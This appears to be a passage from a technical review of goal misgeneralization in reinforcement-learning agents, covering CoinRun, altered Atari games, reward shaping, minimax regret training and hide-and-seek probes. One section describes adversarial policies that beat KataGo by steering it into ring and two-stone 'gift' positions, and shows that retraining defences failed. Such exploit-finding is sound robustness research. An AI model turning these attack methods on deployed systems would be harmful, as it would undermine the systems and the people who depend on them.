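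Shah and colleagues trained agents with coins spread evenly over only the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agents still collected coins placed anywhere. They used a different training algorithm than Langosco and colleagues did and averaged the results over ten training runs.

This works less well in some games. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they spread the cheese over a larger region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This may be because an agent that detours to the corner loses little reward when the cheese is usually nearby, whereas an agent that runs past a coin and never turns back loses the whole reward.

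The researchers knew which property to vary in both games, but designers often don't. This is part of the appeal of methods such as minimax regret training, which search for situations where the agent does badly.

Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. It compares images from the altered levels with images from training and proposes two reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end. A person looks at an example of each and picks the right one. After 100,000 more training steps with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, without a human choice, got it in 65.42%. These are the developers' own results, but they illustrate that one choice between two pictures can supply information about the goal that 200 million steps of reward had left out.

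### When the reward already favours the intended goal

CoinRun is an extreme case because the two goals earn exactly the same reward in training. Shah and colleagues describe a game in which the two goals earn different rewards. The agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward but destroy monsters on contact. The researchers trained some agents on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and then let them play for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, these agents kept collecting shields and collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

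Training always rewarded agents for apples and never for shields. But putting shields first worked well enough for 25 steps, so training did little to teach the agents when to stop. Longer episodes fixed the problem without any change to the reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

Langosco and colleagues found a similar failure in a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. They suggest that key collection was easier to learn because it happened more often than the reward. If so, less frequent rewards could make agents more likely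 to learn shallow features, but the researchers did not vary how often the reward came.

Even a penalty that the agent can observe may not correct its behaviour. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a partner often showed it the way. At test, the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it, thus pursuing the wrong goal, and repeatedly lost points even though its recent rewards were among its inputs. It did far worse than an agent acting at random. When the researchers instead turned the same agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck.

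### Atari games made easier

An agent may score lower on an altered game simply because the game is harder, which reveals little about what the agent learned. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to rule this out by making games easier. Since the source code of the Atari games isn't public, their software, HackAtari, edits the console's memory while a game runs. It stops all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, and removes the monkeys and falling coconuts in Kangaroo. In Space Invaders, it moves the player's shields sideways by one to three pixels, which people often don't notice. In Pong, where earlier agents were found to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, it freezes the opponent while the ball approaches the agent.

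The researchers tested agents on 17 games, with one to four variations of each. Six algorithms learned from the screen image: DQN, three methods derived from it (M-DQN, C51 and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of the game at once. All had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames.

To compare games with different scoring systems, Blüml and colleagues calculated

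change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M and R are the agent's score and a random player's score in the original game, and M′ and R′ are their scores in the altered one. Suppose an agent's score falls from 1,100 to 350, while random play improves from 100 to 200 because the game is easier. The change is (150 − 1,000)/1,000 = −85%. A change of −100% means that the agent is no better than a random player.

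About 130 people recruited online also took part. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People's scores rose substantially in 11 of the 15 games compared and more modestly in two. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation was a new maze.

IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms generally lost more. But across the wider set of variations, IMPALA still scored higher on average than expert human players. An agent can lose much of its score and still play well, so the drop in score is a better measure of how much the agent depends on its training conditions than of how well it plays.

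Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive the objects on the screen, or simplified images of them, instead of the full picture. Colour changes barely affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses. The most robust type, SCoBots, which uses decision trees based on the objects, lost about 20% overall and less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. Describing a scene as objects prevents an agent from relying on colour but not from relying on the wrong object.

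The comparison with people has some weaknesses. Everyone played the altered game last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often agents fail when a game gets easier. An easier game may also offer fewer points. In Kangaroo, for example, players earn points by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys removes those points. A beginner could improve while a strong agent's score fell, even if the agent's regret stayed the same.

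Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The evidence is strongest where a variation targets a specific cue, as in Pong. Stopping the cars in Freeway makes the game trivial for a person, but it also produces a series of images unlike anything in training. An agent could score low there because it relied on a particular pattern of traffic, or because the unfamiliar images disrupted its behaviour more generally.

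### Superhuman Go programs and circular groups

In the board game Go, the reward for winning and losing is exactly what the designers want, and programs have long played better than the best people. Players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers per move.

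In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games against it.

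They trained another attacker against the improved version, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker leads KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This attacker won every game against KataGo without search and 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

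The attacker is not good at Go in general, and amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Others have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

These games have the same rules and reward as training. Only the opponent is different, and it steers play into positions that rarely come up when KataGo plays itself. This is a change of trajectory, much like the ice in the Frozen T-Maze. Whatever feature KataGo uses to judge whether a group is safe is shallow with respect to this change.

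In the original CoinRun levels, no amount of training could penalise an agent for ignoring the coin. In Go, by contrast, misjudging a ring loses the game, so the reward would discourage the mistake if such positions came up often enough. Idealised versions of self-play eventually produce a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's actual training did not produce one.

### Retraining the Go programs

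KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network with more search.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker to beat the current network and training the network to beat that attacker. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board more directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks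 might judge the safety of a group by a local rule that fails on large groups.

| Program attacked | Attacker's strategy | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any retraining | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained on rings | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained for longer | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained for longer | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
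| KataGo, May 2024, with newer attacks added | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds | Ring, from the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Network after nine rounds | Ring, from a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates are not all directly comparable, because more search makes a program harder to beat. The newly trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Retraining made the programs harder to exploit, but none of the defences stopped new attacks, some of which needed only a small fraction of the computation used to train the program.

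The "gift" attack exploits a different kind of mistake. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would need to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. It makes this mistake even though one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

Every attacker in the nine-round experiment used a ring, but the rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against. The network learned to beat each attacker it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games, but what it learned did not transfer smoothly to the next variation. It seems to have learned several shallow features instead of one deep one, even though recognising rings decided the result of many training games.

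Moving a few coins during training helped much more in CoinRun, but the CoinRun researchers placed test coins at random and measured the average result, while the Go researchers trained an opponent to find the program's worst mistakes. Nobody in these CoinRun studies trained an opponent to choose the hardest place for a coin, so the agents that seemed to have learned the right goal may still have had weaknesses.

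The vision transformer's failure suggests that convolution was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, since a program that faces only an opponent with the same habits may rarely explore positions that would expose its errors. They suggest training against a wider range of attacks or a population of different opponents, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another architecture would solve the problem.

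### Behaviour that fits several features

A test can show that an agent fails without showing which feature caused the failure. In the original CoinRun test, the agent didn't reliably go to the coin, but it could have learned either "move right" or "go to the end wall". To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, which supports "move right".

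PPO also trains a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's updates. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no clear difference. It appeared to track the wall while the policy tracked a direction, even though both were trained on the same reward.

An agent that seems to follow colour can be responding to a narrower feature. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result and found that changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training, could reverse the preference. It traced the difference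 to which of the image's red, green and blue channels the agent had learned to use to detect the goal. A yellow object is bright in both the red and green channels, while a red one is bright only in the red, so an agent that relied on the green channel would go to the gem and appear to care about colour in general.

Chance changed which feature the agent learned, even though the reward, the mazes and the algorithm were the same. Researchers who compare two rewards by training only one agent on each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the reward.

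Some researchers have looked inside the network as well as testing behaviour. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made mistakes. Further analysis suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, moving the coin would not have made that state look unusual, and a warning system based on it could not have detected the problem in advance.

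Wang and colleagues looked for the source of KataGo's weakness by comparing its network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Retraining on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This suggests that these channels are involved in the mistake, but they may only reflect an error that arises elsewhere. A stronger test would be to alter them directly and check whether KataGo then defends its ring.

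## Experiments that change the reward or training objective

In CoinRun, agents earned the same training reward whether they went for the coin or ran right. Changing the reward seems an obvious remedy, and researchers have tried several ways to do it. Some add hints to the reward, limit the damage from bad hints, or search automatically for a better reward. Others replace the reward altogether or train for the worst case instead of the average. These experiments measured how training conditions affect performance, but not what the trained networks compute, so any conclusions about features have to be inferred from behaviour.

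### Sparse, dense and shaped rewards

A sparse reward is zero except at rare events. For example, the robot might earn +10 for docking and nothing otherwise. A dense reward gives useful feedback at most steps, for example by subtracting the robot's distance from the charger. A shaped reward adds hints to the task reward, usually because the task reward alone is too rare for the agent to learn from.

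Extra rewards meant as hints can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose the designers keep the robot's original reward (+10 for docking and −1 for any other step) and add 3 for every step towards the charger. From four steps away, the direct route earns 7 from the original reward and 12 from the hints, for a total of 19. If the robot instead paces back and forth, taking 12 steps forward and 8 back and docking on its 20th step, it earns −9 from the original reward and 36 from the hints, for a total of 27.

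Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designers choose a function ψ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from s to s′, they add

F = γψ(s′) − ψ(s)

to its reward. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extras add up to

[γψ(s₁) − ψ(s₀)] + [γ²ψ(s₂) − γψ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀψ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹ψ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀψ(s_T) − ψ(s₀).

Each term in between is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If ψ is zero at the end of every episode, only −ψ(s₀) is left. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, and the optimal policies stay optimal.

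If γ is 1 and ψ is minus the number of steps to the charger, the robot gets an extra +1 for each step closer and −1 for each step back. The direct route earns 7 + 4 = 11, while one step back followed by five forward earns 5 + 4 = 9. The detour earns 2 less, as it did without shaping.

### Why shaping can still affect features

The proof compares the returns of finished policies and doesn't cover how an agent learns them. Until the robot first docks, its original reward is −1 at every step, whichever direction it moves. With the potential, good and bad steps earn different rewards from the first move. The robot may therefore head for the charger after little training and rarely see the far corners of the room again, so its features develop from a narrower set of states.

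The size of this effect depends on the algorithm. Potential-based shaping lowers V(s) and the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, ψ(s), so the advantage A = Q − V doesn't change. An algorithm with exact advantages would make the same updates on average with or without shaping. Real algorithms estimate these quantities from limited experience, and shaping changes the errors in their estimates.

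In the Frozen T-Maze, one potential might draw the agent along the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, while another might draw it along a shared path after both. Neither potential changes which policies are optimal, but the agent can use its location in place of the signal only when the paths are separate. The first potential could therefore encourage the shallow feature and the second the deep one, although none of the studies below tested this.

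Shaping also can't separate two cues that always occur together. In the robot's original training rooms, a policy that seeks the door earns essentially the same extra reward as one that seeks the charger, even though the designers defined the potential in terms of the charger.

### Distance rewards and easier worlds

*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) compared hints in the reward with changes to the training environment. The agents lived in small worlds and had tasks such as picking up an axe and then catching a deer. In most of the experiments, an agent had one long life with no resets, so if it wandered into a corner it could stay stuck there.

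Every agent earned 100 for completing the task. Some also received a distance reward, which subtracted 0.01 times the distance to the next item they needed and added 1 for picking an item up. Others received a "one-time" reward of 1 for picking up an item and a penalty of 100 for dropping it. A third group trained in a world that was easier at the start. In the hunting task, some deer walked towards the agent. Once it had eaten them, only deer that ran away were left.

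The researchers tested all the agents in the original world, without the easy deer or similar help. The agents trained in the easier worlds did best in every task. Agents trained with reward hints sometimes did what the hints rewarded without doing the task. The fault was in the reward itself, as with the program that paused Tetris. One agent with the distance reward walked up to the axe and then to the deer without touching either, and one with the one-time reward picked up the axe and stood still.

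Co-Reyes and colleagues then added walls to an axe-making task, which made it easier for agents to get trapped in one part of the grid. The easier worlds again produced the best agents, with or without resets, while the distance reward did badly. Without resets, agents with the distance reward spent much of their time in corners, probably because that reward penalises moving away from a needed item, even when an agent must do so to get around a wall. But agents with the one-time reward covered the grid about as evenly as those from the easier worlds and still did worse, so visiting many states was not enough to match them.

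The walls were present during training too, so this experiment doesn't show how a trained agent responds to new walls. The main comparison does include a change of conditions, because the agents from easier worlds had to manage without the help they began with. One of them completed the hunting task when the things it needed were on opposite sides of the grid and never in view together.

The researchers recorded scores, behaviour and the places the agents visited, but not features. Both approaches also relied on the designers' knowledge of the task, one in the reward and the other in the arrangement of the world. Making objects and other characters move or appear at random more often during training was simpler and needed less of this knowledge. Co-Reyes and colleagues report that this raised the share of test tasks solved without resets from 0% to 70%, even though the test worlds were static.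 A policy acting at random also reached a wider range of states in the more random worlds. However, a 0.5 probability of random change per step worked less well than 0.1.

### Limiting the influence of bad hints

Robotics engineers often combine many hints into a heuristic reward and spend a long time balancing it against the reward for the task. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, propose a method called HEPO that adjusts the balance during training. Let J(π) be a policy's expected return from the task reward and H(π) its expected return from the heuristic reward. HEPO trains one policy, π_H, on the heuristic reward alone, and a main policy that aims to

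maximise J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H).

Each policy collects half of the experience, and both learn from all of it. The main policy's reward at each step is wr + h, where r is the task reward, h is the heuristic reward and w is a weight of at least 1. The algorithm raises w when the main policy does worse at the task than π_H and lowers it when the main policy does better. The adjustable penalty weight in constrained reinforcement learning works the same way, but is applied to safety instead of success at the task.

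With perfect optimisation, the constraint would be unnecessary. The policy that maximises J + H scores at least as high on that sum as π_H does. Its heuristic return H can't exceed that of π_H, which already maximises H, so its task return J must be at least as high. The constraint therefore matters only because real training falls short of the optimum. HEPO mainly helps an imperfect learner avoid sacrificing task return for heuristic return, and it doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the best policy for the task.

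Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks with expert-written heuristic rewards. On average, a policy trained with HEPO had a 62% chance of beating one trained on the heuristic reward alone. Potential-based shaping, built from the same heuristics, did no better than training on the task reward alone. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the guarantee for potential-based shaping rarely holds in practice. A weaker interpretation is that the guarantee concerns optimal policies, and training didn't reach them.

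In another study, twelve graduate students with varying experience of robotics and machine learning each wrote a heuristic reward for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet, watched the resulting behaviour, and revised the reward. Half of them worked with HEPO and half with PPO. The researchers then trained both algorithms on all twelve final rewards, which made the comparison fair, although six designers per algorithm is a small sample. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is PPO with the expert reward, HEPO scored 0.94 and PPO 0.44, averaged over the middle half of the runs. HEPO did significantly better with nine of the twelve rewards. Two students had made a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

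These experiments trained and scored the agents on the same tasks, without testing new conditions or measuring features. HEPO's gain depends on having a correct task reward to check the hints against, and the door-seeking robot would pass that check.

### Choosing a reward by its results elsewhere

In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) choose the training reward using a policy's scores in other environments, which provide a check that the training reward cannot. They consider a case where a developer can see everything that happens in one training environment but receives only a single score from each of the others. For example, a client might report how well a program did on a private network without sharing any records.

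The researchers used four tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo: balancing a pole and moving a simulated hopper, cheetah or ant. The training environment had the normal physical settings. In each of 25 validation environments, they multiplied two settings, such as body mass and floor friction, by factors between 0.1 and 3.

The method works at two levels. An outer search proposes 60 sets of reward weights at a time. Each set defines a reward

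r + ν₁φ₁ + ν₂φ₂ + …,

where r is the original reward, the φ's are normalised measurements of the body's state and the agent's action, and the ν's are the weights. PPO trains one policy with each reward for 81,920 steps, always in the normal environment. The search then scores the 60 policies by their average original reward in the validation environments, uses the ranking to propose new weights, and starts the next round from the best policy. This continues for up to 100 rounds. Unlike potential-based shaping, the added terms can change which policy is optimal.

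The comparison included ordinary PPO, trained only in the normal environment, and domain randomisation. Domain randomisation picked its training environments at random from the normal environment and all 25 validation environments, with full access to what happened in them. The final test used 100 new environments from the same range of settings.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Domain randomisation | Reward chosen by validation |
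|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| Cheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

Ordinary PPO's training scores rose and then levelled off, while its test scores stayed well below them. With the chosen rewards, validation and test scores rose together. Policies trained with these rewards also performed well in most tasks when one of the two physical settings went beyond the validation range, up to 4.5 times its normal value, but they performed much worse when both settings went beyond it.

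Usaratniwart and colleagues ran each method only five times. None of the differences was statistically significant after they corrected for making eight comparisons, which lowered the p-value threshold to 0.00625. For the pendulum and hopper, the comparison with ordinary PPO gave 0.0079, the lowest value this test can produce with five runs per method. The experiment was therefore too small to produce a significant result, even if every run with a chosen reward beat every run without one.

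It is also unclear whether the new rewards caused the improvement. Over 100 rounds, the method trains 6,000 policies for a total of about 490 million steps, compared with 30 million for ordinary PPO, and repeatedly keeps the policy with the best validation score. That selection could help even if the reward never changed. Suppose the robot's training rooms always have the charger beside the door, but a few validation rooms do not. If one of 60 robots happens to learn to recognise chargers, the method will select it for its higher validation score, whatever reward it trained on. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the search with a fixed reward.

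Access to the validation environments is therefore the best-supported explanation for the gain. The researchers measured only returns, so the policies may have learned features that track mass and friction, or a cautious way of moving that works across many settings.

### Replacing the reward with reference values

Yang (2026), in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, argues that a reward compresses the designers' knowledge into a single number, which the agent then has to decode. His alternative, prescriptive policy learning, uses no reward. The designers choose a key quantity q that the agent can influence directly, such as a lander's vertical speed, and write a formula for its recommended value q̃ in each state. They then judge each action by how much closer it brings the quantity to that value:

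½(q̃ − q)² − ½(q̃ − q′)²,

where q′ is the quantity after the action and q̃ stays fixed at its earlier value. Yang calls the expected value of this expression the principle coefficient.

Suppose a lander is falling at 3 metres per second and the recommended speed is 1. If the lander fires its engine and slows to 2, the action scores ½ × 2² − ½ × 1² = 1.5. If it leaves the engine off and speeds up to 3.5, the action scores ½ × 2² − ½ × 2.5² = −1.125. The algorithm raises the probability of actions with high scores without adding up later rewards. The formula for q̃ accounts for the future instead, because it sets a lower recommended speed near the ground.

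Yang compared this method with reward-trained agents on three tasks: flying through gaps in a series of barriers, landing a spacecraft, and moving a two-jointed arm to a target. In the barrier task with moderate wind, his agents reached 90% success after about 4,200 steps, compared with 10,000 for PPO. In the lander task without wind, they took about 20,000 steps and PPO took 520,000. With the standard arm, they took 40,000 and the best reward-trained method, soft actor-critic, took 165,000. Yang tested PPO only once every 10,000 steps in the barrier task, so it may have reached 90% earlier, and the difference there may be smaller.

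He also tested the finished policies in harder settings without retraining them.

| Training setting | Harder test setting | Success without retraining | Success after training in the harder setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers, moderate wind | Strong wind | 100% | 100% |
| Lander, no wind | Wind | 72.5% | 84.6% |
| Standard arm | Coupled joints | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Arm under gravity | Varying payload and motor strength, with noise | 86.2% | 95.2% |

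These are changes of dynamics, and the policies still worked well under most of them. However, Yang reports transfer results only for his own method, so they don't show that reward-trained policies would have transferred less well. The reward-trained agents did much worse when trained under gravity (soft actor-critic succeeded 38% of the time, prescriptive policy learning 99%), but this compares how well the methods learn in a harder setting, not how robust their policies are after training.

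Much of the advantage comes from the designers' knowledge. The formula for the barriers uses the position of the next gap, the lander's uses the strength of its engines, and the arm's uses the lengths of its links to calculate the joint angles that reach the target. A simple controller that followed the arm's reference values without any learning succeeded every time on the standard arm. Learning did help under gravity, where the best version of this controller succeeded only 69% of the time.

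How the algorithm used this knowledge also mattered. When Yang gave PPO the same principle coefficients as rewards, it learned the barrier task more slowly and almost never succeeded with the lander or the arm. PPO adds up rewards over many steps, whereas prescriptive policy learning judges each action by its immediate effect.

Yang concludes that the agents learned the principles behind the tasks, but he measured success and behaviour, not features. The method also does not solve the red door problem, even if the designers compute the recommended direction from the charger's true position.

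### Minimising the worst-case regret

Ordinary training maximises the average return, so failures in rare situations lower it only slightly. Minimax regret training keeps the same reward but minimises the policy's largest regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a situation and the return the policy gets. This objective gives more weight to situations where the agent could do much better.

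Suppose the charger is beside the red door in 99% of training rooms and somewhere else in the other 1%. The best possible return is 7 in both kinds of room. One policy heads for the door, and another heads for the charger but is slightly slow in every room because it has to look around first.

| Policy | Regret in common rooms (99%) | Regret in rare rooms (1%) | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
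| Door-seeking | 0 | 27 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Charger-seeking, slightly slow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Training on the average favours the door-seeking policy, while training on the largest regret favours the charger-seeking one. Training on the average would favour the charger-seeking policy only if the rare rooms made up more than about 1.9% of the total, since 27 × 0.0185 ≈ 0.5.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this contrast. The setting has a true goal, a proxy goal and a set of levels, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. In a distinguishing level, a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall more than C short of the best return for the true goal. In every other level, pursuing the proxy perfectly is also best for the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training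 and a larger share β of deployment. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the theorems allow an error of ε.

- If α is no greater than ε, some policy within ε of the best average training return pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than βC short of the best return in deployment.
- Every policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum has a return within ε of the best possible in deployment.

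For example, suppose α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8. A proxy-seeking policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the allowed error, but it can lose more than 0.72 in deployment. Minimax regret training to the same accuracy limits the loss in deployment to at most 0.02.

The second result follows because the agent can see which level it is in. A single policy could therefore be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore also on average over any mixture of levels.

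The first result shows that a bad policy can count as nearly optimal, but it doesn't show that training will find one. The second requires that training can reach the same levels as deployment and that the reward is correct in them, though the designers don't need to know the proxy in advance. If the agent can't tell which level it is in, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

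### Minimax regret in grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea by training agents with PPO in three maze games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison. Under domain randomisation, which here means drawing levels at their normal frequencies, an agent needed a fairly large share of distinguishing levels to learn the true goal.

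| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed with domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and at the proxy goal, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failing to learn the game.

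No current method carries out the minimax calculation exactly, so the researchers used two approximations. Prioritised level replay stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with either method learned the true goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some versions of the methods worked with fewer. In most cases, the methods worked by greatly increasing how often the agent trained on those levels.

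Estimating regret requires an estimate of how well the agent could have done. One method used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level, and the other used an exact solution computed by a program written for each game. Agents trained using ACCEL with exact solutions learned the true goal in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. However, computing exact solutions depends on designer knowledge that would be hard to obtain for realistic tasks.

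Without exact solutions, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests. The distinguishing levels there have ten keys but only three chests, so an agent seldom gets a high return by luck. If the agent never gets the best possible return, the method underestimates its regret and treats a level that the agent plays badly as nearly mastered. ACCEL's ability to generate many similar levels made this problem worse, apparently because it increased the influence of the wrong estimates on training.

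Both methods also got worse as distinguishing levels became rarer. Level replay can only repeat levels it has already encountered, and the edits in the main ACCEL experiments never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In another experiment, ACCEL learned the true goal even when the original training levels included no distinguishing ones, as long as its edits could create them. The designers had to allow edits that moved the cheese, without needing to know that the agent would head for the corner.

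The researchers measured the agents' performance, not their features. For Cheese in the Corner, they also kept one maze fixed and moved the cheese to 122 different positions. Agents trained with the stronger methods, or with more distinguishing levels, reached the cheese in a larger share of these positions. Some agents succeeded in only part of the maze, so testing just one new cheese position could have made them appear to have learned the true goal.

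## Experiments that limit speed, energy or information

Limits on speed, energy or information could push an agent towards either deep or shallow features. Researchers have tried all three, but they usually measured either what the network represents or how the agent copes with new conditions, not both.

### Seven versions of hide and seek

*Visual Hide and Seek* tests how training conditions affect the features an agent learns. An agent called the hider moves around a simulated room with obstacles and tries to avoid a seeker. The hider sees only what is in front of it and has no memory. The seeker follows a fixed program. It chases the hider if the hider is visible, otherwise goes to where it last saw the hider, and then patrols a set of points. The hider trains with PPO and receives a reward of 0.001 for each step it survives and −1 when the seeker catches it.

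The researchers trained seven hiders from scratch. The basic hider moves at 2 units per second and the seeker at 1.5, although the paper elsewhere describes them as equally fast. The slower hider moves at 1, so the seeker can outrun it, and the faster hider can accelerate. A fourth hider has the basic speed but faces a seeker that patrols at random, and a fifth faces the random seeker in rooms where the obstacles also vary. The last two receive a visibility reward, which adds 0.001 for each step out of the seeker's sight and subtracts 0.001 for each step in it. One has the basic speed and the other can accelerate.

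After training, each hider played 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The researchers trained two probes on the middle layers of each network, one to predict whether the seeker could see the hider (self-visibility) and the other to predict whether the hider could see the seeker. For comparison, they did the same with untrained networks, which have random weights but still pass on some of the information in the image.

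| Hider | Average survival (steps) | Episodes survived | Self-visibility probe: trained / untrained | Gain (points) | Seeker probe: trained / untrained | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 500 | 45.36% | 75.17% / 64.42% | 10.8 | 90.83% / 76.83% | 14.0 |
| Faster | 526 | 34.02% | 77.92% / 60.17% | 17.8 | 89.67% / 72.92% | 16.8 |
| Slower | 73 | 1.03% | 81.08% / 68.92% | 12.2 | 83.50% / 78.33% | 5.2 |
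| Random seeker | 277 | 22.68% | 94.58% / 64.92% | 29.7 | 96.42% / 77.83% | 18.6 |
| Random seeker and rooms | 291 | 17.53% | 95.00% / 71.17% | 23.8 | 95.92% / 79.08% | 16.8 |
| Visibility reward | 236 | 18.56% | 94.92% / 66.17% | 28.8 | 95.75% / 77.50% | 18.3 |
| Visibility reward, faster | 406 | 32.99% | 63.17% / 60.00% | 3.2 | 78.08% / 72.23% | 5.9 |

The researchers conclude that a moderate handicap produces the best features. They plot self-visibility accuracy against survival time and fit a curve that peaks in the middle. They argue that a hider with too severe a handicap fails to learn, while one with a large advantage can just run when the seeker gets close and doesn't need to know much else.

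### Speed, reward or variety

The slower hider provides little support for this conclusion. Its self-visibility accuracy was 5.9 points higher than the basic hider's, but its untrained network already scored 4.5 points higher than the basic hider's untrained network. Training therefore added only 1.4 points more for the slower hider than for the basic one, and it added more for the faster hider than for either. On the seeker probe, the slower hider gained the least of the seven hiders. It also barely learned the game, surviving 73 steps on average, compared with 46 for a hider that moves at random.

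The peak in the curve at intermediate survival times comes from three hiders, all of which moved at the basic speed. Two of them faced a random seeker, and the third had the visibility reward. The other four hiders show no such peak.

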